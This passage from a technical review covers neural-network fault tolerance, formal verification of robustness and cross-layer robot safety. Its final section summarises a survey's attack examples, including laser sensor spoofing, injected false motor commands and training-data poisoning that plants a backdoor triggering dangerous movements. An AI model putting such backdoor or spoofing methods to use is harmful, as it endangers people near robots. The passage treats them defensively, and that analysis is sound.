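The comparison may also have been a harder test of clipping than the original. Ghavami and colleagues used a 32-bit fixed-point format, with 15 bits for the whole-number part of a weight. Flipping any of those bits changes a small weight by 1 to 16,384. So 15 of the 32 bits can do damage, rather than mainly one, and the smaller errors are more likely to stay below the clipping threshold. Hoang and colleagues do not state their number format, so results at the same fault rate may not be comparable.

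Independent work supports the basic idea. When Hong and colleagues trained AlexNet with a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6, the share of weights vulnerable to a single bit flip fell from 47% to 3%. In tests by Ghavami and colleagues, clipping, which sets faulty values to zero, did much better than a method called Ranger, which reduces them to a large limit. With Ranger, the network still passed on a large wrong number.

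### Working around permanent faults

Even a few permanent faults in an accelerator can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, simulated a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add units modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. Four faulty units out of about 65,000 cut a speech-recognition network's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%. The loss is this large because each unit handles many weights in turn, and a stuck high-order bit corrupts the running total every time.

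Their first remedy, fault-aware pruning, removes the faulty units from the calculation. A factory test locates them, and a bypass circuit sends the running total around each one. This has the same effect as setting the unit's weights to zero, but loading actual zeros would not be enough, since a stuck bit could still corrupt the total. The bypass makes the grid about 9% larger. In the digit and speech networks, pruning alone barely reduced accuracy until more than a quarter of the units were faulty.

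Fault-aware training then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. With half of all units faulty, the speech network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and AlexNet lost 8. But every chip has different faults and needs its own training run. For AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues cut this from an hour to 12 minutes with little loss of accuracy when a quarter of the units were faulty. At that rate, retraining for a million chips would still take 200,000 hours of computing. Two later methods from Shafique's group, eFAT and Reduce, are designed to reduce the computing needed for this chip-by-chip retraining.

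Fault-aware mapping avoids retraining by choosing which weights the network loses to faulty hardware. Engineers can reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, without changing the network's answers. SalvageDNN, by Hanif and Shafique, reorders them so that the least important weights fall on the faulty units, then prunes those weights. ReSpawn applies fault-aware mapping and training to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses.

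All of these methods depend on an up-to-date map of the faults, so they suit manufacturing defects, which a factory can find before sale, better than faults that appear as a chip ages. Clipping works without a map, so it can also protect against faults that appear during use. Zhang and colleagues left memory faults out of their tests, assuming that error-correcting codes can handle them. That assumption is less certain for devices too small to include such codes.

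### Faults in large language models

Large language models are many times bigger than these image networks, but one wrong bit among their billions of weights can still lower their scores. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped a single bit in each trial, using three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, 16-bit floating-point numbers and 13 benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, the largest loss was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5.01 points on tasks where a model writes out a solution or a program.

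One flipped bit in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights is a fault rate of about 10⁻¹¹, roughly 50,000 times lower than the rate at which the unprotected AlexNet lost about 22 points. The top exponent bit is a likely cause here too. If every bit was equally likely to flip, about 6% of the flips hit that bit, which would be enough to explain the multiple-choice losses. However, the experiment assumes that a fault occurs during every answer. Real faults are far rarer, so most users would seldom notice the effect.

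The timing of the fault also mattered. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the multiple-choice tests, the first token determines the answer, so later faults did almost no harm. Errors in calculating that first token usually did the most harm. In longer answers, a corrupted weight often did more damage than a single wrong calculation, because the model uses the weight for every later token.

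*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined rare failures that averages can hide. Liu and Chen stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random, or about 200,000 bits. In most of the 500 trials, the model still predicted text nearly as well as before. The integer format helps because no flip can make a weight extremely large. In 26 trials, though, the model's predictions collapsed. Liu and Chen examined some of these cases and found single flips that could cause a collapse on their own.

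The flips they traced affected weights that multiply the same input in one layer. Most inputs to that layer lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but this one reaches about 6. A weight error $\Delta W$ changes the output by

$$\Delta y = x \, \Delta W$$

where $x$ is the input. The same flip therefore does about 30 times as much damage at this input as at an ordinary one. This is also a problem for clipping, since very large values are part of the model's normal operation. A low threshold would remove them, and a high one would let many errors through.

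Liu and Chen instead spread the large input across many others. They multiply the inputs $X$ by a matrix $Q$ and the weights $W$ by its transpose. Because $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the two changes cancel out:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

If $Q$ spreads one input evenly over 768 inputs, a value of 6 becomes about $6/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.22$ in each, so no single weight has an unusually strong effect. To save time, the actual method mixes all but the most sensitive inputs less thoroughly. None of the tested models collapsed with this protection in experiments of 1,000 random trials. The method needs no retraining and adds less than 0.6% to storage. On a data-centre processor, reading a prompt took 5 to 14% longer and writing each token took 0.5 to 10% longer. The method protects only the weights in the model's main matrix multiplications, so faults elsewhere can still cause a collapse.

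### The three open problems on reliability

Shafique and colleagues list three open problems on reliability: emulating systems under varied operating conditions, keeping them safe after a fault with less overhead than redundancy requires, and stopping a failure in one component from spreading to the next.

Emulation has become much easier, at least for the effects of faults. Huang and colleagues built a tool, LLMFI, that lets a researcher choose the model, the task, the bit to flip and when to flip it. It slows a model down by only about 10 to 15%. However, it does not model the heat, low voltage or ageing that can cause a bit to flip, so it cannot show how often faults would occur in a device in a hot car, for example.

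Researchers are also developing protection with less overhead, mainly by duplicating only the most sensitive work. Huang and colleagues propose that a model generate the first token twice and compare the results before it continues. This would catch many temporary calculation errors with a small fraction of the overhead of a second chip. It would miss a corrupted weight, which would probably produce the same wrong token both times. Rotation makes corrupted weights less harmful but doesn't detect them, so the two methods could complement each other. Neither has yet been shown to have low enough overhead for a small edge device.

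In experiments by Huang and colleagues, faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm, because later layers partly correct errors from earlier ones. Within the final block, the most vulnerable layer was the one that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. A fault there cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Engineers with little memory or power to spare could protect these layers first.

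The problem that Shafique and colleagues describe extends beyond the network, but these fault experiments measure only the network's answers. In a car, the driving software may still reject a wrong answer, so the experiments cannot show how many wrong answers would lead to a wrong action.

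## Proving robustness and combining the protections

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests, and a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Even a small image has too many variations to try them all. A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so if each pixel can stay the same or become one level lighter or darker, there are $3^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{374}$.

Formal verification reasons about all of these images at once. For an input $x$ with the correct label $c$, engineers usually try to prove that

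$$f(x') = c \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A proof covers every image in this range, including those no tester would think of. It covers nothing outside the range, so a second photograph of the same stop sign needs its own proof.

### Four families of methods

Shafique and colleagues sort verification methods into four families.

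| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and SMT solving | The network and the opposite of the property, as logical formulas | A counterexample, or proof that there is none | Slow on large networks |
| Linear programming | The network as linear constraints, with a quantity to minimise | The smallest disturbance that changes the label | Activation functions are not linear |
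| Theorem proving | Mathematical definitions of the network and the property | A proof built from logical rules | Needs expert guidance |
| Incomplete verification | A simplified network whose range of outputs includes all the real ones | A proof, or no decision | Leaves some true properties unproved |

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. If the formula describes the network and states that its label is wrong, any solution is a counterexample, and the property holds if there is no solution. SAT solvers suit networks whose weights have only two possible values. SMT solvers also support arithmetic, so they can handle ordinary weights.

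Linear programming has trouble with ReLU, which bends at zero. One remedy, Big-M encoding, gives each neuron a switch $y$ that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum $z$ lies between $-M$ and $M$, four constraints force its activation $a$ to match ReLU:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le My, \qquad a \le z + M(1-y)$$

The activation equals $z$ when $y = 1$ and zero when $y = 0$. Each neuron whose $y$ could take either value doubles the number of combinations, so 50 such neurons give about $10^{15}$. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but this growth is the main reason exact methods struggle with large networks.

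Theorem proving had hardly been used on neural networks by 2020. The article's only example is a theorem about the perceptron, an early single-layer network. Researchers formally verified the theorem almost six decades after its publication.

Incomplete verification gains speed by giving up precision. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first activation minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron will calculate that it lies between −1 and 1. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the output stays above −0.5, and it raises a false alarm. It can still soundly prove that the output stays below 2, because the calculated range includes every actual output.

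The article's account of false alarms is inconsistent. Shafique and colleagues write that incomplete verification often leads to false positives, which fits the example. They then write that any counterexample it finds is always real, and that the system may still be unsafe if it finds none. This second account describes testing, which can find real failures but cannot rule out others.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries that show the difference. SuperSimple first attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then calculates a range that is sure to contain every output. If that range is too wide to prove the property, the result is "unknown". SobolBox instead estimates the range from sampled inputs, so it can miss the worst output, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence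 but unsound". An engineer can rely on a proof like SuperSimple's, apart from software bugs and rounding errors, and should treat "unknown" as a reason to look further.

### FANNet and the leukemia classifier

Shafique's group applied verification to a small medical network in *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019). The network had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and used five genetic measurements to tell two types of leukemia apart. It learned from 38 samples and correctly labelled 32 of the 34 test samples.

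To find out how much noise the network could tolerate, they used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach. The method works as follows:

1. Translate the network into the model checker's language and check its answers without noise.
2. Choose a wide noise range and let the noise on each input be any whole percentage within it.
3. Search for a combination of noise values that makes the network mislabel the sample.
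4. If there is one, record it, narrow the range and search again. Stop when no counterexample remains.
5. Repeat this for the other samples.

An input $x_i$ with noise of $p_i$ percent becomes

$$x'_i = x_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{100}\right)$$

At ±11% noise, the model checker found no counterexample for any correctly labelled test sample. Some samples tolerated 50% noise, so the 11% figure reflects the samples closest to the boundary between the two labels.

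The guarantee covers only 32 samples, not new patients. It also covers only whole-number percentages of noise, so noise of 10.5% on one measurement falls outside the proof.

There are 23 whole percentages within ±11%, including zero, so five inputs give $23^5 = 6{,}436{,}343$ combinations per sample, or about 206 million for 32 samples. The network needs fewer than 200 multiplications for each answer, so an ordinary computer could have tried every combination. Ten inputs would give about 41 trillion combinations per sample, making a method that avoids trying each one much more useful.

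The counterexamples also suggested a bias towards the leukemia type that made up about 70% of the training samples, since noise was more likely to cause errors in samples of the other type. The 2020 road map had suggested that counterexamples could reveal this kind of bias. However, Naseer and colleagues did not try to find every counterexample, so the pattern may partly depend on which ones the model checker returned. Retraining the network on balanced data and repeating the analysis would help test whether the imbalance caused the bias.

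They also found no counterexamples with positive noise on the fifth input. They suggest that a device could reserve its most precise measurements for the sensitive inputs.

### The six open problems on verification

In 2020, Shafique and colleagues put the limit of SAT-based methods at about 20,000 neurons and listed six open problems. The 2026 competition is a good measure of progress because its organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The table compares the six problems with the competition's tasks and results.

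| Open problem in 2020 | Position in the 2026 competition |
|---|---|
| Modelling non-linear behaviour | Tasks include trigonometric functions and small vision transformers |
| Including real-world uncertainty | Tasks include slanted digits and tiny camera movements |
| Covering all possible inputs | Three tools solved all 12 tasks that covered every state of a small control system |
| Simplifying the problem first | Some networks had special training to make them easier to verify |
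| Combining speed with completeness | The best tool solved 94% of the main tasks in time |
| Scaling to practical networks | The largest network had 138 million weights |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It starts with fast, approximate bounds on a graphics processor. If these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem, for example into one case where a neuron is active and one where it is not, and calculates tighter bounds for each. SuperSimple uses similar bounds without splitting and solved only 1,551. Shafique and colleagues had suggested the kind of compromise α,β-CROWN makes, in which a fast incomplete method gives up some speed to settle more cases.

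Progress on real-world uncertainty is less impressive. The camera tasks involve movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving car. The tasks that covered every possible state had only two to six inputs, while even a small colour photograph has thousands.

Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some tasks for the network with 138 million weights involve changing only a single pixel. The vision transformers have at most three layers and 76,000 weights, and they label only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. For language, the competition uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers a range of values for each number. A new wording of the same question may fall outside those ranges.

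Image classifiers still do much better in attack tests than in proofs of robustness. Ladner and colleagues include results for CIFAR-10 networks trained to make their robustness provable. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the best of these networks was provably correct on 35.49% of images, and its accuracy on clean images was 57.19%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison was 75.28% accurate against attacks of the same strength and 93.6% accurate on clean images. An engineer who wants a proof currently has to accept a much less accurate network.

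Some proofs are missing because of the verifier's limits. With changes of up to 2/255, a standard network was provably correct on 66.04% of images and a wider version on 60.28%. But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the standard one, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network may therefore be more robust.

AI has begun to do some of the expert work in this field. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to build the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. This is a strong result because the software has to combine several advanced methods correctly.

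A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, no matter who writes the verifier. The competition's organisers can test a counterexample by running it through the network, but they don't require the tools to supply a proof that another program can check. They partly make up for this by including problems whose answers they already know and by hiding counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. Requiring checkable proofs is a longer-term goal.

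A proof also applies to only one set of weights. If a memory fault changes a weight, or a factory retrains the network to work around a defective chip, the original proof no longer covers the network on the device. Some verifiers, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, can now analyse changes to the weights as well as the input. Rounding is also a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results.

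### A design framework with five steps

Since one protection can undo another, engineers need a way to choose them together. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, propose a framework with five steps:

1. **Secure training.** Compress an existing network or search for one that suits the chip. Protect its training by encrypting the data, training locally or comparing separately trained copies.
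2. **Efficient design.** Reduce memory traffic, allow small calculation errors where they do little harm, and switch off idle parts of the chip.
3. **Resilient design.** Measure how faults affect the network, then add protections such as fault-aware training, FT-ClipAct's activation limits or SalvageDNN's remapping.
4. **Secure hardware.** Watch side channels for signs of tampering, hide details of the design and use formal methods to look for weaknesses.
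5. **Secure inference.** Encrypt the input data, and use quantization or noise filters against adversarial inputs.

The order makes sense, and the designers have to check that each addition still fits the device's limits on memory, power and speed. SparkXD, one of the group's own methods, is a good example of why the goals belong together. Running a spiking network's memory at a lower voltage saved up to 40% of the memory's energy but caused more bit errors, so SparkXD retrains the network to tolerate them.

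The paper says that the framework "ensures" high performance and correct output under diverse threats, but it reports no test of the complete framework. Its results come from separate techniques tested on different networks, including a compression method that reduces memory use by up to 190 times and FT-ClipAct, which improves accuracy on a faulty network. These results are not enough to predict how a device using all five steps would perform.

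Shafique and colleagues recommend FAdeML's noise filters and QuSecNets' quantization for the fifth step. The filters fail against a prepared attacker, and quantization is much less effective against larger changes.

A year later, the group acknowledged in *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022) that the field lacked systematic ways to combine reliability techniques, and that it was unclear how to fit security techniques in with other goals. The group proposed treating reliability and security as design goals from the start, alongside speed and energy, so that a search for a good chip design takes all of them into account.

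### Whether one protection weakens another

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested part of this question directly in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They trained a small image network with three convolutional layers and one output layer on MNIST digits. They trained some versions adversarially, then pruned 20 to 80% of the weights and retrained the network. Finally, they simulated permanent faults by setting a growing share of the remaining weights to zero, without retraining again. They repeated each experiment five times.

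Adversarial training made the network more sensitive to faults. Its accuracy on clean images began to fall at lower fault rates than an ordinary network's, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study that found a similar weakness in fully connected networks, so this result is less likely to be due to chance. They suggest that adversarial training places the boundaries between labels carefully and that faults then push those boundaries back towards the images, but their experiment does not test this explanation.

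Pruning had no clear effect. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in percent. Where faults were present, it also gives the standard deviation over five runs. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | Attacked, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | Attacked, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 | 91.17 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
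| 20% | 98.35 | 92.25 | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 71.07 ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 98.32 | 91.26 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 98.39 | 92.32 | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 78.95 ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 98.33 | 89.59 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

Without faults, even the network with 80% of its weights pruned did almost as well as the full one. This is encouraging for edge devices, which need small networks. With 40% faults, moderate pruning seemed to help, but the unpruned network's results varied too widely for five runs to confirm this. When 80% of the remaining weights were faulty, every version scored between 11 and 13%, close to guessing among ten digits.

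The experiment simulated unusually many faults, but each was mild, because a weight stuck at zero only removes one contribution. It therefore cannot show whether adversarial training also makes a network more sensitive to bit flips that make a weight enormous. The experiment included no hardware protection such as clipping, so it shows how a defence against one threat affects vulnerability to another, but not how two defences work together. A useful next experiment would add clipping to both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network.

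### Cross-layer safety in robots

Other groups now apply the cross-layer approach to robots, where a wrong output can become a harmful movement within moments. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey, divide a robot into four layers: the sensors and motors, the operating system and internal messages, the software that makes decisions, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. They describe three ways in which trouble can spread:

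- An attacker shines a laser at a distance sensor. The software detects an obstacle that isn't there, and the robot brakes hard.
- An unauthorised program joins the robot's internal message system and sends a false speed command. A motor then exceeds its safe limit.
- Someone poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, and a particular scene later triggers a dangerous movement.

The first case is close to Shafique's reason for treating attacks and accidents together, because an accidental reflection can produce the same false obstacle as a laser. In the second case, the false command bypasses the network, so even a perfect proof of the network's robustness would not prevent the accident.

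Feng and colleagues also define safety more broadly than the 2020 article does. They require a safe robot to remain controllable, understandable to people, able to recover and aligned with human intentions, despite faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in its model. This definition covers the risk that the robot carries out the wrong task perfectly, which the earlier definition of robustness leaves out. The three cases are only examples, and the survey lists a full classification of such risks as an open problem.

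*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for robot safety, argues that checking each part separately is not enough because parts that work correctly on their own can fail together if they rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, two backup computers offer little protection against a power failure if they share a power supply. An emergency stop that works as designed can still cause an accident if the robot is balancing or carrying a heavy load.
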